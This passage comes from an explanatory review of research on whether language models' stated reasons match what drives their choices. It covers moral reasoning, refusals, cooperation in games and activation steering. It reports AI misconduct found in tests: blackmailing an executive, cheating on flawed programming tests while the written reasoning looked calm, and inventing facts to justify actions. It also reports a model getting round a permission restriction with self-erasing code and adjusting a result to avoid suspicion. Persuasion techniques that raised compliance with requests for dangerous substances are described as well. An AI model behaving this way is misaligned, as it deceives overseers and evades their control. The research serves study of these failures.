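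The same openings had broadly similar effects on the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. It and the Llama-based model both learned to reason by imitating text from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both picked up the same associations between opening phrases and refusals. The researchers also suggest that imitation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, seems to fit this explanation because its refusals took shape more gradually. But it is also more than twice the size of the Llama-based model, so the training may not explain the difference.

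### Reasoning written by someone else

Another way to test the influence of reasoning is to replace it. The benchmark *MOREBENCH* (2025) mainly scores models' moral reasoning against criteria from moral philosophers, but it also includes such an experiment, with 30 dilemmas that each offer two actions. Experts wrote a good argument for each action. A model first chose an action using its own reasoning. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument and had the model choose again. The table shows how often the choice changed.

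| Model | Argument for the model's original choice | Argument for the other action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 92.3% |

(The paper's text names a Qwen model where its table has GPT-5 mini.)

The experiment shows that text put in place of the model's own reasoning strongly influences its choice. The paper concludes that chains of thought are probably faithful in this setting, but that doesn't follow. Faithfulness concerns whether the model's own reasoning reports what produced its choice, and the experiment removed that reasoning. A model could be easily influenced by inserted text and still give an inaccurate account of its choice when it writes its own reasoning.

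The paper also points to a link between the quality of models' reasoning and that of their final answers. The correlation was 0.47 after adjusting for length, which could be chance with so few models, and 0.21 without the adjustment. Even a strong correlation wouldn't establish faithfulness, because a model that writes well about ethics will tend to do so in both its reasoning and its answers.

The model may also be responding only to the action an argument recommends, rather than to its moral content. An argument for refusing the landlord gives reasons, such as the harm to the tenant, but it also makes clear that it supports refusing. If the model also refused after reading that Friday is an unlucky day for deadlines, the harm to the tenant would not have been what persuaded it.

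The researchers could have tested this with material they already had. To check their scoring, they had asked experts to write deliberately poor and mediocre arguments about the same 30 dilemmas. If a poor argument had changed the model's choice as often as a good one for the same action, the quality of the reasons would have mattered little.

Reblitz-Richardson compared moral reasoning with an equally long task that had no moral content. This comparison is better evidence that the subject of the reasoning matters, but it doesn't show whether any particular consideration matters.

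### Supplying the missing fact

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests stated reasons by changing the facts they refer to. A model reads a question and short profiles of several candidates. It picks one, then names a candidate it ruled out and says what was missing from that profile. Rastogi adds a sentence supplying the missing fact and asks again. If the reason mattered, the model should choose the rejected candidate more often than it does after an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

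One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked one of the two, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When the added sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its original answer. The stated reason evidently did affect the choice, but it was a bad reason, because *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question and the model should have ruled it out anyway.

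Such clear cases were uncommon. The table shows the number of questions where only one of the two sentences led the model to choose the rejected candidate.

| Models and options | Questions | Only the missing fact | Only the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | about 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | about 310 | 10 | 6 |
| The first three models, six options | about 550 | 32 | 15 |

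The missing fact had more effect in all three rows, but only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On roughly nine questions in ten, the two sentences had the same effect. Some of the other stated reasons may still be sincere, because a model may have had a second reason to reject the candidate, as Llama should have had with *The Hole in the Wall*.

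Rastogi also added the same sentences to the profile of a candidate that the model hadn't mentioned. The irrelevant sentence produced the experiment's strongest result. With six options, it led the model to choose the rejected candidate but not the unmentioned one on 36 questions, and the unmentioned candidate but not the rejected one on 9. The rejected candidate was often the model's second choice, so almost any change to its profile may have been enough to make the model choose it. Without these controls, a test that supplied the missing fact would have overstated the effect of the stated reason.

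The relevant sentences also read more naturally in context than the irrelevant ones, which may explain part of their effect. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. In a pilot, about 32 percent of the models' specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

The measurement was easy to get wrong. In 17 percent of the answers that could be checked, an early version of the software recorded the model's choice as the option it had just rejected. That version would have produced six significant results instead of four.

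### The same question after a different conversation

If a model refuses to answer a question because it lacks knowledge, it should refuse just as often whatever came earlier in the conversation, unless it learned something from it. Jordan (2026) provides evidence on this in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, although Jordan designed the study to test a persuasion technique. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. People are somewhat more likely to agree to the smaller request than if they had heard it alone.

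Jordan asked nine models 60 questions, for one critical opinion each about a type of institution, such as airlines. Each model received every question both directly and after a more extreme version of it. The table shows how often five of the models answered.

| Model | Asked directly | After a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
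| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Two AI coders read refusals of the 60 questions without knowing the experiment's results. They agreed that 53 refusals were based on lack of knowledge, for instance that the model would only be guessing, and that none were based on the request being wrong. But a larger request gives a model no new information about airlines. If lack of knowledge had been enough to make Opus 5 refuse, it should have kept refusing when the request was larger. The stated reason was therefore at best part of the explanation.

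Some of the increase came from conversations in which Opus 5 gave part of the answer to the larger request instead of refusing outright. In those conversations, it nearly always answered the smaller question too. When Jordan counted only conversations with a refusal, the increase was still between 27 and 34 percentage points, depending on the method.

An easy factual question beforehand also made all nine models less willing to give the opinion, by about 18 points on average. Refusing an extreme request on an unrelated subject made Opus 5 more willing, by about 17 points, but made five of the other models less willing. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic. As with the biased examples in Turpin's experiment, the models did not mention something that had influenced their answers.

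Jordan had predicted that the technique would work on Opus 5 when it refused for lack of knowledge, but not when it refused because it considered the request wrong. The second half of the prediction went untested because none of the 60 refusals were of that kind. In a separate set of requests from public benchmarks, all 20 refusals that a coder examined were on moral grounds, and Opus 5 became no more willing after a larger request. This fits the prediction, but the benchmark requests also differed in other ways. Most importantly, they asked mainly for instructions, code and other things a user could put to use.

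The study also offers some evidence on how well a model can predict its own refusals. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write questions it would find hard to answer, it refused only 22.5 percent of them at least some of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions, using examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered, that figure was 70 percent. The examples gave GPT-5.6 Sol an advantage, but Opus 5 should have needed them less if it had reliable access to what makes it refuse.

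### Persuasion when the harm stays the same

Requests for dangerous information are a better test of moral grounds. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) first tested persuasion on GPT-4o mini, an older model without a chain of thought. Across 28,000 conversations, familiar persuasion principles raised its compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3 to 72.0 percent.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (*PNAS*, 2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues followed this up with three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the requests were for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers compared a prompt that used it with a similar prompt that didn't. Across 126,000 conversations, average compliance was 35.3 percent without the principles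 and 51.3 percent with them. It rose for every combination of model and principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

The substance and its dangers were the same in both versions of a prompt, so a refusal that cites only those dangers leaves out a factor that changed the outcome in roughly one conversation in six. The danger may still have been a real reason. Someone who won't lend out his car because it has bad brakes can give in when a friend pleads, but the brakes were still why he hesitated. Some kinds of persuasion might also change a model's moral assessment by giving it reason to think that a particular user is less likely to do harm.

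The models sometimes recognised a persuasion attempt in their chains of thought, but without a count of how often they then refused, we can't tell whether noticing the attempt helped them resist it. Because the effect persisted, Meincke and colleagues infer that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. That is possible, but the persuasion could also have worked through the reasoning, by changing which considerations the model wrote down. The smaller effect in the newer study doesn't show that reasoning protects models either, because the earlier study used a different model and included an easier request, to insult the user.

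### Changing what the answer could be used for

Jordan's benchmark requests provide some of the best evidence that refusals respond to something morally relevant. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models had sometimes refused, and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four new attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, we would expect that number to be about 29. The topic can't have decided the original refusals by itself, because it stayed the same.

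A model that refuses in order to prevent harm would behave like this, since an explanation is usually less useful to someone with bad intentions than a finished product. It might refuse to write the landlord's letter but explain why false deadlines work on tenants. But a model that had merely learned to refuse requests beginning with "write" or "create" might do the same. Jordan acknowledges that the study can't distinguish between these two possibilities because it didn't compare differently worded requests for the same usable content.

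Refusals did not clearly depend on whether a request would benefit the user or a good cause. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in this respect, and Haiku 4.5 refused 76.5 percent of the self-serving versions and 74.8 percent of the others, a difference well within chance. This result would count against a refusal's stated reason if that reason were the user's selfish motives, but not if it were harm to someone else. For example, a tenant is deceived to the same degree whether her landlord keeps the rent or gives it to a hospital, so a model that refused to protect her should refuse both requests. A model that reacted only to the wording would also refuse both, and Jordan's pairs can't separate these explanations because they didn't vary whether anyone would be harmed.

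## What do internal activations show about cooperative words and choices?

One model may refuse the landlord to protect his tenant, while another refuses in reaction to his wording. They may write identical replies, but their computations have to differ somewhere. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for that difference. They can also change the activations and see whether the words, the choice or both change.

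Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* defines activations as the numbers that a language model computes from its input and uses to produce its output. The model computes them in layers, and each layer adds to the previous layer's results. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next.

Researchers can measure how activations differ between altruistic and selfish replies by averaging them over many replies of each kind and subtracting one average from the other. They call this difference a direction. The invented example below uses activations made up of two numbers instead of thousands.

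| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Average for altruistic replies | 4 | 1 |
| Average for selfish replies | 1 | 2 |
| Direction (the difference) | 3 | −1 |
| An activation during a game | 2 | 2 |
| The same activation after steering | 5 | 1 |

Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs, or subtracts it to push them the opposite way. The prompt stays the same, so a consistent change in the answers must come from the steering.

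Researchers can also use a method called the logit lens to read a provisional answer from the middle of a model. Normally, the model's final step converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's activations instead, skipping the layers in between.

### Steering towards altruism

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They started with 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, and collected replies under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the altruism of each reply from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less. They then calculated the direction at layer 20 of 28:

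x = (1/n) × [(P₁ − N₁) + (P₂ − N₂) + … + (Pₙ − Nₙ)]

Here n is the number of pairs, P is the average activation over an altruistic reply, and N is the average over its selfish counterpart. During a game, they replaced the layer's activation *a* with

steered activation = a + β × x

where β sets the strength of the steering.

In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per reply without steering and 1.1 times at β = 3, while "utility" became ten times rarer.

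The same steering changed both the model's words and its choice, but this doesn't show that the words influenced the choice. To test this, Sun and Zhang would have had to apply the steering while asking the model only for an amount, without an explanation.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. Below β = −2, the model's offers in the dictator game rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Strong steering disrupts the model's computation in general, which could also have made its offers less predictable.

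### More forgiving words, less forgiving choices

The model's words changed more than its choices in the apology game. In this game, the model has caused the other player to lose $100 and can pay up to $100 in compensation. Between β = 0 and β = 5, the judge's altruism rating tripled, but the payment rose by only half.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The maximum payment was $100, so a payment that started above $33 could not have tripled. The steering was also strong enough that the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese, used grandiose language, or gave reasons that didn't match its final choice.

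The results for forgiveness are harder to dismiss. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness direction in the same way, from replies that favoured second chances and replies that favoured caution. They then used it to steer the model in a trust game with a player who had earlier kept everything the model sent. The model could send up to $100, and the other player would receive three times the amount sent. With stronger steering towards forgiveness, the judge rated the replies as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about "rebuilding confidence" by sending small amounts, around $30.

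Sending a cautious $30 may be a reasonable way to restore trust, so the amount sent is an imperfect measure of forgiveness. That explanation applies less well to another game, in which the model could pay $5 to take $15 from a player who had taken too much from a shared pool. In that game too, the model's language became more forgiving while its choices became less forgiving.

The direction came from written replies to dilemmas, so it may reflect the features of forgiving text rather than what makes the model forgive. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) notes the more general problem that directions built from contrasting texts detect a behaviour in the text, when researchers want to steer the model's decision.

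Another weakness is that the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, selected the replies that defined each direction, rated the steered replies, and extracted the model's choices from them. If it overvalues certain phrases, that bias affects several stages of the experiment. Sun and Zhang also tested only one small model.

They did find that the model's own generosity and its expectations of others are partly separate. A direction built from optimistic and pessimistic predictions about other people had a larger effect than the altruism direction on how much the model expected to receive. If researchers could change a model's expectations of its partners without changing its own generosity, they could test whether its cooperation depends on those expectations, as norm-following does in Bicchieri's account.

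### Cooperation that depends on a label

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. In the prompt, they instructed the models to maximise their own points and stated that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own.

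When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt in stages without changing the game's structure. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, with each row including the changes above it.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
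|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name for the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different point values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options called "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models still cooperated almost every time after every change except the last, which replaced only the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In six other randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B's defection also depended on how the game was presented, since it cooperated far more often once the game had no name.

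A model can therefore choose a cooperative option because of its name. It has often read "cooperate" in text that approves of cooperating, and may prefer that word when given two options. Suppose the landlord's software asks a model to choose between two letters called "Be honest" and "Mislead". If the model always picks "Be honest", we still know little about which letter it would pick if they were called "Template 1" and "Template 2". Even if it chose by the name, it could give a good argument for honesty when asked to explain its choice.

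The larger models' cooperation depended on what their partner did as well as on the label. When one of them played against Llama-3-8B with the original labels, both ended up defecting almost all the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the models' play with the equilibrium of a single round, but cooperating wasn't necessarily a mistake. The prompt mentioned many rounds and no final one, and cooperating can benefit a player in repeated games.

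The neutral labels may also have made the game harder to understand. To cooperate, a model has to work out from the payoffs whether "Circle" or "Square" helps both players do well. The models were generally poor at such games. Across 48 random games with neutral labels, Llama-3-70B never came close to equilibrium play, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in 42 percent. Asking the models separately which choices would be best for both players, much as Malenfant asked which choice had the higher payoff, would have shown how much of the drop in cooperation came from misunderstanding.

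### Layer by layer in Llama-3-8B

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to calculate how probable "Cooperate" was compared with "Defect" at each layer of Llama-3-8B, leaving out all other words. Their prompts contained a history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected.

"Defect" was ahead in layers 0 to 23. "Cooperate" then overtook it and reached 95 percent at layer 30, but fell to 39 percent at the final layer, 31. With neutral labels, the reading for the cooperative option peaked at layer 8 and declined to 15 percent by the final layer, without the late rise.

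The researchers also examined the base model, before its training as an assistant. Its reading for "Cooperate" rose to about 99 percent and stayed high, which suggests that the tendency came from pretraining and that later training suppressed it. This conflicts, at least for this model and prompt, with Li and Shirado's suggestion that later training makes some models generous. The comparison comes from an earlier version of the experiment, and the researchers have since replaced several other results from that version.

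The readings are easy to overinterpret because they ignore every word except two. If a layer gave "Cooperate" a probability of 0.0019 and "Defect" a probability of 0.0001, the reading for "Cooperate" would be 95 percent, although both words are very unlikely. In this experiment, the readings compare the two words at a point where the model was about to write something else. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and without any intervention the model's text continued "Please respond with your answer."

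The evidence from larger models is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say that the final reading matches how much each of three models cooperates when it reasons step by step. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final reading, at 82 percent, but its distance from equilibrium when reasoning step by step was 0.00. They describe this as full cooperation, but on their scale 0 means that both players defected and 2 means that both cooperated.

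### One direction in several games

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in one game also works in others. It might not if the model's generosity were only a reaction to the wording of that game. They had the model play the dictator game under two prompts, one calling it "a generous decision maker" and the other "a selfish decision maker". It gave away 49.1 percent of its money as a generous player, 22.1 percent as a selfish one, and 46.4 percent when the prompt used neither word.

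Zhang and colleagues analysed the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features are often easier to interpret than raw activations because many respond to a recognisable theme. They selected 2,048 features, about 0.02 percent of the total, that distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one. These features also had to show the same difference in eight other pairs of prompts, which used different amounts of money or words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic".

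They then ran the generous prompt but gave some features the values they'd had under the selfish prompt. Replacing the features that were relatively more active in reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, while replacing an equal number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the selection lowered it by 0.6 percentage points. The reverse replacement increased giving under the selfish prompt, so these features influence the choice.

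Zhang and colleagues combined the features into a steering direction and used it in other games, with prompts that didn't describe the model as generous or selfish. In the trust game, adding the direction raised the model's investments from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of its money, and subtracting it lowered them to 2.8 percent. The direction also changed contributions in the public goods game. It had almost no effect on three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model give larger numbers.

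This is better evidence of a general influence on social choices than a result from one game would be, but it is less clear that the influence is altruism. In the ultimatum game, steering in the generous direction raised the smallest offer the model would accept. An altruistic player has no obvious reason to reject low offers, since rejection leaves the other player with nothing. A preference for equal shares would explain the higher minimum better, and it also fits the dictator game, where the same steering moved the model towards an even split.

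Even that preference might be more about numbers than people. A useful further test would be to ask the steered model to divide 100 litres of paint between two sheds. If steering made an equal split more likely, the direction would represent something broader than fairness to another player.

Zhang and colleagues also provide little evidence about the reasons a model gives. They calculated the choices from the probabilities of the answer's first token, so the model didn't have to write an explanation. Some features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely and others made "zero" and "minimal" more likely, but these words describe an allocation as much as a reason for it.

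### A reason for refusing to discuss yoga

Researchers have studied refusals this way for longer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open models and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests.

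In one example, researchers asked Google's Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga. The model normally listed them, but with the direction added to its activations, it refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and that poses can strain the body. The request was the same both times, so the added direction caused the refusal, even though the model gave a plausible and partly true reason about yoga.

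The added numbers may have caused the refusal directly, and the model then wrote the kind of explanation that usually goes with one. Or they may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, in which case its explanation would accurately describe its altered state. We can't tell which from the averages, because the models refuse most of the harmful requests.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that precede the reply. Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers also added a question about whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly",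 while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, because the model answered "Certainly" instead of refusing. The second is less convincing because, as the researchers explain in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the refusal direction encourages words associated with refusing, such as "No". The answer may have stayed the same for that reason, even if the model's judgement of harm changed.

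If the separation holds, a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, and the paper reports such cases. If the model then writes that it is refusing to prevent harm, its explanation contradicts its internal representation of the request.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. Information about harm can be read from the middle layers, while the change in activations that accompanies a refusal grows in the late layers and points in an almost unrelated direction. Refusal may still depend on the information about harm, since one can cause the other even when their directions differ.

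*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a small Qwen model's refusals tracked whether a request was actually harmful more than whether it contained alarming words. The model still refused 59 percent of harmless requests that contained such words, compared with 8 percent of those that didn't. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that a separate direction in a model's activations, which represents its persona, affects whether a refusal the model has computed appears in its answer.

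It's also doubtful that models have a single representation of harm. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* found that different categories of harm have related but distinct directions, and that a direction can reflect superficial features of the wording. So a direction derived from requests about weapons may not show whether a model represents harm to a tenant given a false deadline.

### Choices that are readable before the reasoning

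A model with a chain of thought could in principle work out its reasons before choosing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small reasoning models do this when deciding whether to use a tool, such as a weather service. A simple measurement of the activations, taken before the model wrote any reasoning, usually predicted the decision. Given one request where the model went on to use a tool and one where it didn't, the measurement ranked them correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

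That doesn't prove that the models had already decided. The request often makes it obvious whether a tool is needed, and a measurement could pick up those cues before the model has used them to decide. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered the models along the direction that separated the two decisions. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

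In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model said that it couldn't play music. With steering towards tool use, it reasoned that the user might want the song and that the volume control was the available function, so the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Two judge models compared the reasoning with and without steering. In one set of tests, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering led Qwen3-4B to use a tool. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support its action. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it with a weak argument.

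This is strong evidence that a reasoning model can argue for a choice that something else pushed it towards, but weaker evidence that the argument had no effect. The steering continued while the model was reasoning, so it may have changed the choice by changing the reasoning. In the experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, different chains of thought led to different outcomes for the same request. Deciding whether to use a tool also involves no moral norm, and models may take longer to settle moral choices.

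### What steering proves

Successful steering shows that adding certain numbers to a model's activations can change its choice, but not that the model normally relies on those numbers to choose. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos give an unusually clear example of this difference.

Besides adding their cooperation direction, they tried "clamping" it, which fixes how far an activation lies along the direction. They did this at the last token of the prompt in a single layer. They also recalculated the direction three times from new examples. The new versions were almost identical to one another but nearly unrelated to the original. The table shows the resulting probability of "Cooperate" compared with "Defect", which was 39 percent without any intervention.

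| Direction | Added at high strength | Clamped at a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 93% |
| Three recalculated versions | over 99% | 8 to 51% |
| Three random directions | 0 to 16% | 4 to 11% |

Adding the recalculated directions steered the model even more strongly than adding the original, but clamping them mostly failed to produce cooperation. With the addition test alone, all four would have looked like good candidates for the model's cooperation mechanism. Adding them at that strength also made the model's text collapse into repetition. Clamping left the text fluent, so it is the better test, but a high clamped value may still lie outside the range that occurs in ordinary games.

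Steering also can't show which norm a direction represents, if any. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used their original direction in the stag hunt, where each player gets 4 points if both hunt a stag, 3 for hunting a hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting a stag alone. Adding this "cooperative" direction made the model more likely to hunt hares, the less cooperative choice. They take this as evidence that the direction represents more than the word "Defect", but it is also evidence that the direction doesn't represent cooperation in general.

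To show that a model refuses because the tenant would be harmed, researchers would need to show that some internal state changes when she knows about the joke, and that the refusal depends on that state within its normal range. None of these experiments shows both for a norm that a model cites in its own explanation.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of this research uses small open models because outside researchers can't see the activations of models such as Claude, though their developers can. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, it used stories about characters experiencing that emotion to find a corresponding direction in the model's activations. Anthropic says the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

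In the blackmail test, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction increased that rate, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it. Anthropic also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Adding the "desperate" direction made it cheat more often, and in some cases its written reasoning remained composed and methodical, with no sign of the desperation that had made cheating more likely.

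Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the emotions themselves influence behaviour. People use emotional language to describe situations such as having few options left, so a direction for desperation may partly capture the situation. Steering with that direction could then change behaviour even if the direction is only a proxy for what normally drives it.

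Peiris draws on Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests where the model could take destructive actions, directions for positive emotions made it more destructive and directions for negative emotions made it less so. A direction for perfectionism, a personality trait, also made it less destructive. These directions may all have affected how carefully the model treated the situation. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly reports that steering small models with emotions often changed their choices in games, but not reliably in the way people would expect.

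The assessment also describes two cases in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it got around a restriction on its permissions with code that then erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to make its result look less suspicious. According to Peiris, features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, and a tool that translates activations into words described part of the activity as "cleanup to avoid detection". Such readings can reveal considerations that a model leaves out of its answer. Peiris lists no steering experiments for these two cases, so it is unclear whether the features helped cause the concealment or only reflected it.

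## Which evidence tells a sincere reason from a learned phrase?

Researchers outside the large companies can't read the activations of the most capable models, but they can change a request and count how often a model refuses. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. In 33 of them, the researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, but Snoswell and colleagues found none that investigated whether the justifications were the real grounds. Their search ended in July 2025, so it missed later work such as Rastogi's experiment with missing facts.

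A good test using the landlord's letter would vary four things separately: whether the letter would mislead the tenant, how the landlord words his request, whether the situation looks like a test, and the downside of refusing. An experiment that varies only one of them leaves the others as possible explanations.

### A test for the landlord's letter

It is hard to remove the harm without also changing the wording, because an honest landlord has no reason to mention a false deadline. One solution is to put the alarming words in both versions. In each, the landlord asks for a letter saying that the offer lapses on Friday at noon, and says he wants the tenant to sign before she looks at other flats. He then adds one of these:

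- "She suspects the deadline is false. She is right, because nobody else has applied."
- "She suspects the deadline is false. She is wrong, because somebody else signs on Friday."

A model that reacts to words such as "false" should refuse both versions, while one that refuses because the letter would deceive the tenant should refuse only the first. Refusing the second could even hurt her, since she might keep looking at other flats and lose this one without warning.

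Another way to remove the harm is to make the tenant a friend who has agreed to the joke. To vary the wording instead, the researcher keeps the deadline false but has the landlord ask for "a little nudge" and mention that Friday is "more of a target than a cut-off".

In the private version, the model handles the landlord's correspondence and finds the request among forty messages about keys, parking and repairs. The prompt shouldn't include a statement that nobody is watching, because real landlords rarely say so and it might suggest a test. In the version where refusing has a downside, the model has a monthly target for signed leases and will miss it if it refuses. A request for a harmless notice about a boiler service is included to check whether the model refuses to write to tenants at all.

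The table gives invented refusal rates for the four processes that could lie behind the original refusal.

| Version of the request | Harm to the tenant | Surface cues | Signs of a test | Ban on tenant notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False deadline, original wording | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| True deadline, nearly the same wording | 20% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Tenant in on the joke, nearly the same wording | 20% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
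| False deadline, tactful wording | 90% | 30% | 90% | 95% |
| False deadline, among ordinary messages | 90% | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| False deadline, refusing misses a target | 80% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Notice about a boiler service | 2% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

Refusals of the original request can't show which process produced them, however often the model refuses. In this example, even a model that cares about the tenant refuses the request with the true deadline 20 percent of the time, because it may not believe the landlord or may object to hurrying her.

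The version in which refusing means missing the target is the hardest to interpret, because a model with a sincere reason to refuse may give in to meet the target, while a model that refuses by reflex may keep refusing. It therefore helps to include a case where refusing the true deadline also means missing the target. If the harm affects the model's choice, the model should still refuse the false deadline much more often than the true one.

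The column for signs of a test applies to a simple model that refuses whenever it detects a test. A cleverer model could infer that the researcher wants it to write the letter when the deadline is true. It would then behave exactly like a model that cares about the tenant in every version except the private one, where the two would differ only if the forty messages looked real.

### What one answer is worth

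Suppose the researcher wants to compare just two explanations, a sincere concern about the harm and a phrase learned along with certain surface cues. She can update her opinion after each answer:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this answer if the reason is sincere / chance if the phrase is learned)

With the true deadline, the sincere model writes the letter 80 percent of the time and refuses 20 percent of the time. The model with the learned phrase writes it 10 percent of the time and refuses 90 percent of the time. Writing the letter therefore favours sincerity by 80 to 10, or 8 to 1, while refusing favours learned phrasing by 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1. Refusing the original request favours neither, because both models refuse it 95 percent of the time.

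Suppose she starts out thinking that learned phrasing is four times as likely as sincerity. She then tries three unrelated scenarios with the harm removed, and the model complies in two and refuses in one. If the same rates apply to each scenario, the evidence favours sincerity by 8 × 8 / 4.5, or about 14 to 1. Her final odds are about 3.6 to 1 in favour of sincerity, or a probability of 78 percent if these are the only two explanations.

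The result of this calculation depends on the rates, which are guesses. If a model with a learned phrase refused the true-deadline request half the time instead of 90 percent of the time, compliance would favour sincerity by only 1.6 to 1. Researchers could get better rates by training one small model to refuse requests with particular words and another to respond to the harm, then running the whole test on both. Rates measured this way would be better than guesses, though they might not carry over to large models.

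### Why a hundred answers can be worth two

If the answers to the true-deadline request depend on something peculiar to that prompt, it is wrong to multiply the odds each time the request is repeated. Doing so would make ten compliant answers favour sincerity by 8¹⁰, or more than a billion to one.

For example, the model with the learned phrase might always refuse nine out of ten wordings and always accept the tenth. If the researcher happened to choose the tenth and asked it ten times, she would get ten compliant answers, but the evidence would still be only 8 to 1, the same as from one answer.

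Statisticians have a standard formula for less extreme cases:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

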